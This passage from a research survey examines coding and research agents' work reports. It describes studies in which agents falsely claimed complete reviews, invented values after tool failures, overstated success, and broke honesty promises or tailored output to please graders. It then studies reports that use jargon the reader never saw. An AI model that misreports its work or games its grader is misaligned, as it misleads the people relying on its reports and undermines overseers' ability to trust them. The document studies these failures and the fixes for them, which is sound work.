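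In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, it explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. It admitted the gap in only 19.6%. The share of incomplete runs in which the agent misled the reader, by a false claim or by silence, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Some of the files contained planted defects. Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed 58% of them, while reviews that had opened every file missed 32%. A false claim like "I reviewed all the files" would therefore have made the engineer too confident in the result.

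Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so their percentages don't apply to everyday work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to that. The researchers checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' own records and found that 37% of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the work.

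Agents made many of these claims after doing real work. One agent merged a developer's changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another ran a style checker with a filter that kept only the summary line, then reported "All clean". The summary line showed that the check had run, but a later check found a formatting error. A grader who saw the passing tests or the finished check might well have believed the agent's report.

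That matters if a grader like this supplies the reward. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for appearing to finish a task, since saying that a tedious job is finished always takes less work than finishing it. They didn't test this, but they note that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

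The most direct evidence that models respond to graders in this way comes from Apollo Research and OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other described the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

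The copy that had learned that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. Both started with the same abilities, so a lack of ability can't explain the gap. For copies of a version from earlier in the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader grew during training. However, the released o3 had further training, and breaking a promise isn't quite the same as writing a misleading report.

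### Are vague claims safer?

If a model can lose its reward for making a false claim, making one that nobody can check might be a safe way to earn it. This could explain sentences like "The change makes the import considerably more robust in real-world conditions".

Bottman and Oblomkov tested part of this idea. They asked small models whether a short Python function was correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input that made the function fail, and earned a reward of $r$ only if a program confirmed the failure. The answer "correct" earned a fixed reward of $b$ without a check, as it would if the available tests had missed the bug.

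Suppose a model is checking a buggy function and gets a reward of $r$ for a working counterexample or $b$ for calling the function correct. If it finds a counterexample in 70% of its attempts, looking for the bug earns $0.7r$ on average, while calling the function correct always earns $b$. When $r$ and $b$ are equal, the false answer therefore earns more on average. In experiments, models trained with $0.7r$ well below $b$ learned to call nearly every buggy function correct, while models trained with $0.7r$ higher than $b$ kept reporting bugs.

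When the reward for finding bugs was three times this break-even level, the models made the opposite mistake and called about half of the correct functions buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov also ran the experiment on logic puzzles, where a simple classifier could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity after the model had almost stopped giving it.

Training can favour a claim because nobody will check it. Whether it favours a specific claim, such as "This function is correct", over a vague one can depend on whether the grader checks. Suppose a grader gives any vague claim 0.6 and gives a specific claim 1 unless it finds the claim false, in which case it gives 0. If the model's specific claim has a 50% chance of being true and the grader checks it, the claim scores 0.5 on average, which is less than the vague claim scores. If the grader never checks, the specific claim scores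 1 whether or not it is true.

Vague prose should therefore benefit from being hard to refute only when somebody tries to refute it. A grader who doesn't check will favour made-up details, as happened in the shop. When the product information didn't cover a feature, the assistant admitted uncertainty in 62% of cases before training and 10% after. Definite claims that the product had the feature replaced most of those admissions. Wen's reading model likewise learned to produce convincing statistics.

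This makes it doubtful that the reward models described earlier gave vague answers higher scores because those answers were harder to refute. The reward models had no way to look anything up, so a wrong detail would often not have lowered an answer's score. They may have learned to favour broad coverage. A proper test would be to train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with a grader that checks details and one with a grader that doesn't, and then count how many of each copy's claims an observation could refute.

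### Explanations without any pressure to mislead

Agents can make false reports without being rewarded for misleading anyone, because they may have no sign that something went wrong. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested what agents do when a tool fails to return a value. Depending on the prompt, they made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25% of cases. Their honesty depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the failure. Agents that received an explicit error reported it honestly. Adding a sentence to the prompt to name a failure state also cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten.

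Suppose a tool for counting lost records crashes and returns a blank. An agent could easily read the blank as zero and tell the engineer that the import lost no records. This false report makes the agent's work look better, but an agent that was never trained on human approval might write the same thing.

Careless reading is another possible explanation. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that research agents often state simpler or stronger conclusions than their sources support, and links this to how little the agents engage with the documents they cite. Some errors also benefit nobody. For example, in one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of fourteen.

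If false reports were all slips like this one, they should understate the work about as often as they overstate it. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 disputed claims and found that 69% overstated success. This imbalance is much weaker evidence of a bias than it looks, because they collected claims that users had challenged and agents had then taken back, and few people challenge a report for being too modest.

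Wen and colleagues also found a hint that their model may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong. They tried a method that uses a model's internal activity to detect bad code. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code, but it did little better than guessing on theirs. It's also possible that their model did have such a sign and the method missed it.

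Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents may have finished nearly every task they met in training, so "do the work and report it" and "report the work as done" always earned the same reward. Training would then not have taught the model to distinguish them, and the difference would appear only on a job long enough for the model to leave unfinished. This explanation requires neither inability nor a reward for misleading. However, Advani found more false claims of success on easier tasks, where agents made them after barely looking around.

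Lack of ability explains invented values after a silent tool failure, and probably many of the small errors in real reports. It explains the unopened files less well, because the record of what the agent had opened was in its context or its helpers', and within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews than weaker ones. It also doesn't explain why the shop assistant told customers things that contradicted its own multiple-choice answers.

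A follow-up question could distinguish between the two explanations in a particular case. After an agent reports a complete review, the engineer could ask which files it never opened. An agent that can't keep track of its work should answer incorrectly about as often as it got the report wrong. If it lists the missing files correctly, as Greenblatt's experience suggests it often would, it had the information to write an accurate report the first time.

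## Agent reports written in words the reader never saw

Asking an agent which files it skipped only helps if the person asking can understand the answer. Jiang and colleagues studied this separately from honesty, testing whether the person who requested some work could understand and use the agent's *reply*, the message it writes once it stops calling tools.

In the R07 case, the requester wanted a small model to answer questions about long documents almost as well as a large one, and asked for a survey of the area and a few feasible directions. Claude Opus 5 searched an index of papers five times, read ten of them, ran 22 simulated studies and wrote notes. It then reported that a retrieval method called HyDE helped with scientific documents but hurt with legal ones, "exactly R07's stated failure mode". It also reported that another result refined "R09", and that passing the setting "reader_size: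 70B" had no effect.

R09, like R07, was a paper's number in the index. A requester who doesn't know which papers these are can't check whether either one supports the claim. The setting is more troublesome because the requester may guess what it means. For example, the agent might have tried to test a 70-billion-parameter model for comparison, and the simulator ignored the request. If so, the project may still lack the comparison it was meant to make, but the requester can't tell from the reply.

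### What makes a reply usable

Jiang and colleagues define a usable reply as one that the requester can interpret using only the reply and what they have already seen, that is in their language, and that answers their request.

An *information gap* is an expression that the requester can't interpret from what they have already seen. The idea comes from research on *decontextualization*, which asks whether a sentence keeps its meaning when read with no surrounding text. "The R2 path" is an information gap in the agent's first report to the engineer about her import, but it wouldn't be if one of her own files had used that name.

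A reply can also be clear but fail to answer the question. If the engineer asks whether the import is now fast enough to finish overnight and the agent replies, "I rewrote the loader and updated the tests," she learns what changed but still doesn't know whether the import will finish in time.

None of the three conditions concerns truth. A second model, the checker, compares each reply with the record of the agent's work and lists factual errors and important results that the reply leaves out.

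### Finding the gaps

A reader model, Gemini 3 Flash, stands in for the requester and is instructed to read as someone who knows the field's common terms but hasn't seen the agent's work. It lists the questions this reader would need answered to understand the reply, and ties each one to exact words in the text. For R07, the question is which paper the number refers to. Software adds a question for any identifier that appears in both the reply and the agent's private context but not in anything the requester has seen. It drops questions about file names, since the requester can open the files.

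The model then looks for answers, first near the unclear words, then in the rest of the reply, and finally in the requester's materials. It has to support each answer with a quotation. Without that rule, a language model might give a plausible guess, as the commenter did with "3-submission backtest budget". The model found no answer for R07, R09 or "reader_size: 70B", and any one of these gaps would have been enough to fail the reply.

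To test the reader model, five people with research backgrounds judged 300 replies, seeing only what the requester would have seen. The table compares the reader model's judgments with those of the majority.

| | People failed the reply | People passed the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reader model failed it | 171 | 34 |
| Reader model passed it | 20 | 75 |

They agreed on 246 of the 300 replies, or 82%. Some agreement would occur by chance, because both failed most of the replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

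$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.82 - 0.55}{1 - 0.55} = 0.60$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both had kept their totals of passes and failures but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When Jiang and colleagues compared each person with the majority of the other four, they got kappas from 0.57 to 0.68. The reader model is therefore about as reliable as one of these annotators, but individual annotators often disagree about whether a reply is usable.

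Its verdicts did track how much trouble people had. The majority failed 71% of replies with one gap and 94% of those with two or more. People also took longer over the replies they failed, a median of 85 seconds, compared with 50 for those they passed.

However, the majority of annotators failed 26% of the replies in which the reader model found no gap. The reader model had already failed some of these for not answering the request or for using the wrong language, and the 20 in the table are the ones it missed completely. It also found only 61% of the passages that most annotators had marked as obstacles. It may be missing ambiguous sentences, because a model that settles on one meaning would not generate a question about the other.

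A commenter on *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* argues that weak language models are poor substitutes for people who lack context, because the two misunderstand text in different ways. The agreement figures partly address this objection, but only for readers who know the field and have followed the project from the start.

### How often replies failed

The main experiment used eight models from seven families. Each worked on four projects: finding mislabelled examples in a dataset, answering questions about long documents, changing the price of a subscription, and redesigning how new users get started with a piece of software. Two projects were in English and two in Chinese. In each project, a script sent the agent 15 messages over three sessions, which gave 480 replies in all. The agents' general instructions didn't mention who would read the replies.

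The reader model failed 258 of them, or 54%. A *tool-using turn* in the table is an agent message that calls at least one tool.

| Model | Failed, all replies | Failed, no tool use | Failed, three or more tool-using turns | Median tool-using turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 67% | 89% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% | 71% | 71% | 4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 53% | 43% | 62% | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 43% | 68% | 2 |
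| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 56% | 76% | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 50% | 63% | 50% | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48% | 39% | 63% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 20% | 54% | 1 |
| All | 54% | 48% | 70% | 2 |

The overall rate could be too high, because the reader model also failed 31% of the replies that people passed. It failed 90% of those that people failed. If it made mistakes at the same rates here, the share $p$ that people would fail should satisfy

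$$0.90\,p + 0.31\,(1-p) = 0.54$$

which gives about 39%. But those error rates come from the 300 test replies, which had more gaps than these 480. In a later blind test on 83 of the agents' ordinary replies, people and the reader model failed almost the same share, 52% and 51%. The figure of 54% is therefore reasonable, though uncertain.

Failures were most common after three or more tool-using turns, when 70% of replies failed, compared with 40% after one or two. Part of that difference is because Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used the most turns and also failed most often. But six of the eight models failed more often after three or more turns than after none, and even GPT-5.6 Sol failed more than half the time.

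Replies written without any tool use still failed 48% of the time. When writing one, an agent may already have had a whole session of earlier work in its context, including names it had never explained.

Length doesn't explain the difference between the best and worst models. Anthropic reports that in its tests of longer conversations, Opus 5's responses were "lengthier and more detailed than is desirable". In this experiment, though, Opus 5's median reply had 2,645 characters, only slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 2,552.

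### What the requester was missing

Jiang and colleagues sorted the failures into six kinds. A reply could have several, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of failure | Example | Share of failed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer to something unseen | "R03", a paper in the agent's index | 46.1% |
| Coined label | "crn_hierbm25_L" | 42.2% |
| Request not answered | A list of changes with no result | 28.3% |
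| Unexplained term from the field | "CUPED adjustment" | 23.6% |
| Wrong language | English where the requester wrote in Chinese | 6.6% |
| Missing background | Two scores compared without the sample size | 1.6% |

In 128 of the 222 failed replies with gaps, the first gap came in the first third of the text, so a requester would get stuck before reaching most of the results.

Some of the unexplained terms may not have needed explaining. CUPED is a standard technique for making website experiments more precise, and an analyst who had run such experiments might well know it. This matters most for GPT-5.6 Sol, since 44% of its failed replies left a term of this kind unexplained. But expertise wouldn't tell the analyst which paper "R03" refers to.

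### From the notes into the reply

An agent can use a label it coined many times before a person sees it. Suppose an agent runs dozens of studies and names one of them "crn_hierbm25_L" so that it can find the result again. It records the score under that name in its notes, which the software loads into the agent's context at the start of the next session. When the requester asks which method worked best, the agent reads the name and score in its context and writes that "crn_hierbm25_L" won.

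An expert might recognise "bm25", a standard formula for ranking documents by their words, and guess that "hier" means hierarchical. But they still wouldn't know what "crn" and "L" mean. If the label refers to the version that searches chapters before paragraphs, the agent could have written that "the version that searches chapters before paragraphs" won.

Jiang and colleagues searched each agent's context for the first appearance of 198 coined labels. Of these, 24.2% first appeared in a file the agent had written, 23.2% in memory loaded from an earlier session, and 5.6% in instructions the agent had sent to other tools. The other 47% first appeared elsewhere in the context or in the reply itself.

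The experiment may have encouraged this, because its general instructions told every agent to keep a running file of notes. An agent that took no notes would have had fewer places to store a label. A label that appears in both the notes and the reply didn't necessarily come from the notes, since the agent might have used it anyway. A better test would replace the labels in the notes with plain descriptions and have the agent write its reply again.

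Still, the work doesn't force agents to write this way. GPT-5.6 Sol received the same requests, and none of its 18 failed replies contained an unexplained coined label. It used fewer tools than Opus 5 and never filled its context, so it may have had fewer labels to repeat. But MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.6 Plus also had a median of one tool-using turn and never filled their contexts, and such labels appeared in 31% and 27% of their failed replies. Training may account for the difference, but this experiment didn't test that.

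People see the same habit outside experiments. A comment on *Superhuman Articulacy* quotes a sentence that Tamay Besiroglu reported Claude Fable 5 writing during a coding task: "The morning's slim-scan fix cured the scan hang". Besiroglu thinks the model makes up code names while reasoning about a problem. Another user wrote that Fable's report after a nine-hour task made sense but took far too much effort to decipher, as if the agents had developed their own dialect.

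### Telling the model what to write

One possible remedy is to tell the agent what its reader has seen. To test this, Jiang and colleagues chose 256 points where an agent was about to reply, kept the earlier work fixed, and had the agent write the reply again under different conditions.

One condition added a notice to the agent's general instructions that the user had seen only their own messages and the agent's replies, and none of its tool calls, outputs or notes. Another added a message just before the reply that repeated the notice, with instructions to answer the latest message first, then give what was done, the result, the next step and where to find the evidence. The agent also had to define any name the user hadn't seen.

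In three further conditions, the model wrote the report in a new conversation, in case its working context was the problem. It received either the full record of its work or a list of results it had written beforehand.

| Condition | Failure rate | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.52 | 1.41 |
| Notice about the reader | 0.50 | 1.34 |
| Requirements for the reply | 0.43 | 1.07 |
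| New conversation, full record | 0.47 | 1.37 |
| New conversation, list of results | 0.49 | 1.45 |
| New conversation, full record and requirements | 0.42 | 1.16 |

Only the two conditions with requirements produced a clear improvement. The requirements lowered the failure rate by 9.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 16.8. Also writing in a new conversation made almost no further difference.

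The failure rate was 2.7 points lower with the notice, but the interval runs from an increase of 5.2 points to a reduction of 11.2. The notice may therefore have had no effect, or it may have worked about as well as the requirements. Results varied widely between models. With the notice, Opus 5's failure rate rose from 0.72 to 0.84 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 0.66 to 0.44, but each figure is based on only 32 replies.

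Part of the requirements' advantage may also come from their position. They came immediately before the reply, while the notice was in the general instructions, possibly far above it. No condition tested this by placing the notice alone just before the reply.

A role-playing study gives another reason to doubt that a notice is enough. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models play characters who couldn't understand or hear something in the scene. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The character knows no Spanish, but the model can read the sentence. When a companion asks what they said, one model had its character mention the mirror and the warehouse.

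Zhang paired every scene with a second version that had a different hidden object and place, to measure how often a model would be right by guessing. Across 11 models with publicly available parameters, characters used information spoken in a language they didn't know 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. The figure was 68 points in scenes where the model, asked separately, had correctly said that the character couldn't understand, so the models didn't apply this knowledge when writing.

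The comparison with agents' replies has limits. Five of the six commercial models that Zhang tested rarely made this mistake, including Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to the model with the most failed replies. Removing everything the character couldn't perceive stopped the mistake, but that fix wouldn't work for an agent, which needs its results in context to report them.

The requirements also made replies more accurate. The average reply had 0.53 errors, down from 0.73, and 0.54 omissions, down from 0.68. This may be because an agent has to check what a name refers to before defining it. These counts are less certain than the failure rates, because Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the checker's judgments with people's. The checker was also given at most the last 120,000 characters of the work, so it could have counted a true statement about earlier work as an error.

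### Having a second model rewrite the reply

Some users can't change an agent's instructions, or already have a reply they can't follow. For these cases, Jiang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrite the original reply once under the same requirements, using the request and the record of the work. The rewrite cut the failure rate from 0.52 to 0.36. Errors and omissions fell from 1.41 to 1.13 per reply.

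Opus 5 wrote in one reply that "read_file truncates at ~8k characters". The rewriting model explained instead that the tool for viewing files cuts off long ones at about 8,000 characters. It could make such changes because it had the record and could look up what "read_file" was. With only the reply, it would have had to guess or leave the name alone.

A model doesn't have to write good reports by default to improve another model's. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed on half of its own replies in the main experiment, but when it rewrote other models' replies, it lowered Opus 5's failure rate from 0.72 to 0.47 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.25 to 0.13. GLM-5.3's failure rate stayed at 0.59.

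These gains could have been partly artificial, because the requirements closely match what the reader model looks for, but a blind test with people also favored the rewrites. Five annotators judged replies at 83 points, each seeing either the original or the rewrite at any given point, without knowing that another version existed. On average, 52% of annotators marked the original as failing and 32% marked the rewrite as failing. This difference of 20 percentage points (interval 9.5 to 32.1) is slightly larger than the one the reader model found. The test didn't cover requirements given directly to the agent, so the gains from those have no similar confirmation.

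Another experiment tested whether a model can write usable replies if it gets several attempts. The researchers ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller model, on their own computers. At each of 100 points, it wrote 16 replies under the original conditions and 16 more in a new conversation with the requirements. A reply counted as usable only if the reader model accepted it twice.

| Replies written | At least one usable, original conditions | At least one usable, with requirements |
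|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 52% |
| 4 | 65% | 84% |
| 16 | 81% | 97% |

Four attempts with the requirements did slightly better than sixteen without them, producing a usable reply 84% of the time. With a 52% chance per attempt, that figure would have been about 95% if every point had been equally hard, so some points were much harder than others.

A person would probably accept fewer of these replies, because in the test on 300 replies, people rejected about a fifth of those that the reader model passed. Using the same model to choose the best of many attempts could also favour replies whose faults it misses.

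### Beyond four scripted projects

The scripts let Jiang and colleagues give every model the same requests, but real people respond to what they read. After the reply about R07, a person would probably ask which paper that was and then see the answer. The scripted requester sent its next message regardless, so names could go unexplained for longer. On the other hand, the experiment did not include readers who were tired, in a hurry or new to the project.

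Failure rates also varied by project, from 41% for the subscription price to 66% for the mislabelled examples. With only four projects, another set could easily have produced a different average. The models are also no longer the newest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) dates GPT-5.6 Sol to July 2026, and Anthropic has since compared that model and Opus 5 with two later ones, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

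Some evidence comes from real work, though it concerns what reports leave out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 programming sessions and found that an agent's final report referred to about one in eleven of its actions. That isn't necessarily a fault, since few people want to read about every file an agent opened.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result from 37 programming tasks. The agents scored 94% on questions about the state of their work, such as which tests had failed and what risks remained, but a model that had read only their reports scored 52%. Most often, when a fact was missing, the report mentioned its subject but didn't say enough about it. One report, for example, mentioned a test with a fake version of a database tool, but the agent had written two test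 scripts and the report didn't explain what either did. Merely mentioning the missing fact in such reports didn't help the model answer, but adding the evidence behind the fact raised the model's score by about 19 points more than the mention did.

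## Why training may favour shorthand over explanation

Training might explain why some agents copy their working vocabulary into reports while others, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, explain any labels they coin.

People have proposed three ways this could happen:

| Proposed cause | Fault it should produce | Change that should reduce the fault |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges can read the agent's whole record, so a report earns nothing by explaining it | Names that the record explains and the report doesn't | Showing the judge only what the requester has seen |
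| Agents learn to write for other models | Terse notes that another agent with the same files could use | More training on reports for people |
| Hard problems reward dense notation, which spreads from reasoning into replies | Arrows, symbols and missing verbs | Rewarding readable reasoning, or not penalising its length |

*Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* makes the proposals about judges and other models, but presents them as an outsider's guesses. Anthropic has published relevant observations, but they don't directly test any of the three proposals on reports written for people.

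### A judge that can look things up

Suppose a developer trains an agent to speed up the engineer's database import. The agent tries several versions of the program. In its notes, it calls the one that reads files in parallel "R2", the memory limit "the guard", and a run with an empty cache "a cold run". The training software then has the agent write two reports from the same record. One is "The version that reads files in parallel still runs out of memory when the cache is empty." The other is "The R2 path still trips the guard on cold runs."

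An LLM judge receives the request, the whole record and one report at a time, and scores each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy and completeness. It can look up "R2" in the note that defines it and confirm the rest from the log of the failed run. Both reports are accurate and mention the remaining problem, so both score 0.9. A judge with only the request and the report couldn't tell what the shorthand version meant, and might give it 0.4.

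The formula for the optimal model shows what these scores would do:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{clear})}{\pi^*(\text{shorthand})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{clear})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{shorthand})}\; e^{(r_{\text{clear}} - r_{\text{shorthand}})/\beta}$$

With equal scores, the last factor is 1, so training leaves the balance between the two reports unchanged. With scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is about 22,000, and the shorthand almost disappears. Training with a judge that has the full record therefore doesn't create a habit of using shorthand, but it also doesn't remove one that came from somewhere else, such as copying names already in the context.

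A small penalty for length would turn this indifference into a preference for shorthand. Suppose the trainer deducts 0.01 for each word. The clear report has 17 words and the shorthand has 10, so the shorthand now scores 0.07 more. If the two were equally likely before training, the shorthand ends up about four times as likely. These numbers are invented, but any penalty per word favours the shorthand when explanation adds nothing to the score.

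A judge needs the full record to catch an agent that claims to have reviewed every file but never opened some of them. But the record also lets the judge understand names the agent never explained, so leaving them unexplained doesn't lower the score. Telling the judge to imagine a less informed reader might not be enough, since the open models in Zhang's role-playing study often used information that their characters couldn't have understood.

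It is hard to establish from outside how often judges get the full record. *Superhuman Articulacy* asserts that they often do, but gives no source. Anthropic confirms that a model grades behaviour for reward in some of its coding environments (sets of training tasks), but its discussion of these graders doesn't specify what they read. The proposal also can't explain an unclear answer when a chatbot responds to a single question without using tools, because the judge and the reader then have much the same text.

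### Writing for graders and other agents

Agents also write for helper agents and for their own later sessions. If these readers work well from terse notes, training does not reward the agent for writing fuller ones.

But a helper agent starts with a new context, and after compaction an agent no longer has the passage that defined "R2". If neither can find a definition, the helper may work on the wrong version of the import and the whole attempt may receive no reward. Training for such readers should penalise names that nobody can look up. It should penalise names defined in a file less, because an agent can search a project for "R2" in a second. The engineer could search too, but she delegated the job to avoid that kind of work.

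Researchers could test this by giving replies that people couldn't interpret to a fresh copy of the agent, once with the original agent's files and once without. If the copy understands "R2" only when it has the files, the reply was clear enough for an agent in the same workspace but not for a person. If the copy understands it without the files, models may share conventions that people don't know.

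The best public evidence that models adapt their wording to a model grader comes from Anthropic's system card. During training, researchers noticed signs that a version of Mythos 5 was taking its grader into account, almost always without mentioning it. They looked for these signs at 50 random points in each transcript, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. Most descriptions indicated only that a grader existed, but some indicated that the model was choosing its actions to please one. Both kinds became more common during training, mainly in coding environments where Anthropic considered the graders easy to exploit.

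The tool sometimes invents descriptions, so the researchers also experimented on the model's internal activity, weakening the pattern that distinguishes writing code from writing code for a grader. The model then became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed the user's instructions. Its rewards also fell, which suggests that some of them had come from these habits.

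That is evidence of writing for a grader, but these habits make a report longer than it needs to be. A report that includes "I followed your instructions exactly and made no unrelated changes" may still mention the R2 path without explaining it. Anthropic didn't measure shorthand in this experiment, and the model differed from the final Mythos 5 in ways that could have changed the results. Signs of grader awareness were also much rarer in the company's everyday use of the model than in training.

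### Notation for hard problems

A model's reasoning text serves a different purpose from its reports. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards correct answers, so the reasoning can take any form that helps the model reach them.

Anthropic found an extreme case when it used other Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts. Near the end of training, Mythos 5 began its attempts at a card puzzle in ordinary English, but most long attempts drifted into incomprehensible text full of invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. The puzzle seems to resemble FreeCell, a solitaire game in which a player can set a few cards aside in spaces called cells. In one excerpt, "{6♠ 9♥}+1" appears to mean that the six of spades and the nine of hearts are in cells and one cell is still free.

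Read that way, the notation is useful because it records the state of the game in a few symbols. A person solving the same puzzle on paper might invent something similar. Much of the excerpt is harder to justify as useful, including a run of skull emojis and a long scream of frustration in capitals. Some of this text may help the model, and the rest may be harmless drift that training does not discourage.

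A penalty on length could encourage dense notation more directly. *ExpThink* (Bian and Zhang, 2026) tracks the shortest correct solution a model has found for each problem. A correct and concise attempt earns full reward, a correct but wordy one earns less, and a wrong one earns nothing. On mathematics tests, this shortened responses by up to 77% and improved accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) penalises a long attempt only if the model already solves the problem and has produced a shorter attempt. The model was trained only on mathematics, but its reasoning also became shorter on other kinds of task, and its performance held up or improved.

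So a habit of brevity can spread beyond the problems on which training rewarded it. However, a model can shorten its reasoning either by dropping repetition and dead ends or by putting each thought into fewer words, and a token count doesn't show which it did. These are also published methods, and their publication is weaker evidence than a developer's statement that it used one to train a released model.

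Researchers have not settled whether strange wording helps a model reason. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) used an AI judge to look for meaningless passages in reasoning. In an informal experiment with the open model QwQ, a researcher inserted passages of reasoning and had the model answer from them. Less legible passages led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after adjusting for length, so the model may just have benefited from having more reasoning. Evidence on mixing languages conflicts. DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language lowered R1's performance, but other researchers found that single-language responses were more accurate on logic problems.

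In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether stronger models leave out steps that weaker ones need. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. They gave small models increasingly long opening portions of each piece and recorded how often these models reached the right answer, since reasoning that skips steps should help them less.

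More accurate models tended to produce less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39, but this relationship is fragile. The correlation is only about −0.17 when calculated from the overall rankings of the 12 models, and not every model fits the pattern. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and ranked eleventh for helpfulness. Kimi K2 Thinking was also among the most accurate but ranked first for helpfulness, so a model can evidently reason well in text that a weaker reader can use.

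Roytburg and colleagues also scored the reasoning with two ordinary reward models and one that grades individual steps. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the scores were almost unrelated to how much the reasoning helped the small models. Training with these graders would give a model little reward for filling in missing steps. The study tested the reasoning on small language models, though, and people may have trouble with different things.

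This proposal explains unclear reports only if dense reasoning also spreads into replies. Anthropic's observations are mixed. In the transcripts with illegible reasoning, the model typically returned to more normal language shortly before using a tool or answering a person, which suggests that it can keep the two styles separate. But pilot users complained that its writing was dense and hard to follow in places, and that it volunteered less explanation of its ongoing work. OpenAI's goblin example shows that a habit can spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. Arrow chains could have spread into replies in the same way, or the model could have picked them up from engineers' notes in its training data.

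### Do metaphors save words?

The user who collected and translated Fable 5's metaphors thinks they may be another kind of compact notation. For example, Fable writes that a file "argues back" when it means that the file contains evidence that may conflict with what somebody said. The user suggests that giving each object a role like this expresses a relation between several things in a few words, and that a capable model can keep track of many such relations at once. If the model then reasons from the metaphor, the metaphor has to preserve the original relations.

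The user's literal versions are mostly longer than the originals, but this supports the idea less than it seems to, because they were written to explain the metaphors, with no attempt to be brief. The plain versions below are shorter paraphrases of the same translations.

| Fable 5's wording | Words | Plain version | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The files argue back, the talk doesn't" | 7 | Files can contradict what we discussed | 6 |
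| "Build instruments that would rather die than guess, then thank them when they do" | 14 | Build tools that stop with an error instead of guessing, and welcome the errors | 14 |
| "The run day speaks first" | 5 | Do the run before everything else | 6 |
| "a suite that has bitten you vouches for its teeth" | 10 | Tests that have caught bugs can catch bugs | 8 |

The metaphors save almost no space. In the last row, plain wording also shows that the claim is close to a truism. The user's translation adds that such tests can therefore be trusted, which doesn't follow, because tests that caught one bug may miss the next.

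Even if the metaphors did make the text shorter, that wouldn't help a reader who can't work out what they mean, and "The run day speaks first" is hard to interpret without the rest of the conversation. The metaphors might still help Fable reason, but this comparison can't test that. A reward for vivid or playful style seems at least as plausible an explanation of Fable's prose.

### Padding, and differences between models

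Many users complain that the prose is too long, which counts against any theory based on saving words. On one programmers' forum, a commenter suggested that Claude Opus packs more meaning into fewer words because models now write mainly for themselves and each other. Others replied that its final answers use many words for little content. *Superhuman Articulacy* also describes models as too wordy and reports often having to ask for a shorter version.

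Padding is evidence mainly against the idea that training rewards brevity everywhere. It is weaker evidence against the proposal about judges, because a judge that never needs an explanation may still reward an extra list of checks or a declaration of good conduct, which makes a report longer but not clearer. Padding could also occur under a penalty on reasoning, since the penalty may not apply to the final reply. Length and clarity can change separately. Every's testers found Fable 5.1's explanations easier to follow than its predecessor's, but the model still routinely exceeded the word counts they asked for.

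Differences between models are harder to explain. *Superhuman Articulacy* points out that a model lacks information about how closely a person has followed its work, and so about how much to repeat. This limit applies equally to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so it doesn't explain why Opus 5's replies failed far more often. The leading developers also all use reinforcement learning on hard problems, so its use alone can't explain the gap. Developers may differ in what their judges read, how they penalise length or how many examples of reports for people they include in training, but outsiders can't compare most of these choices.

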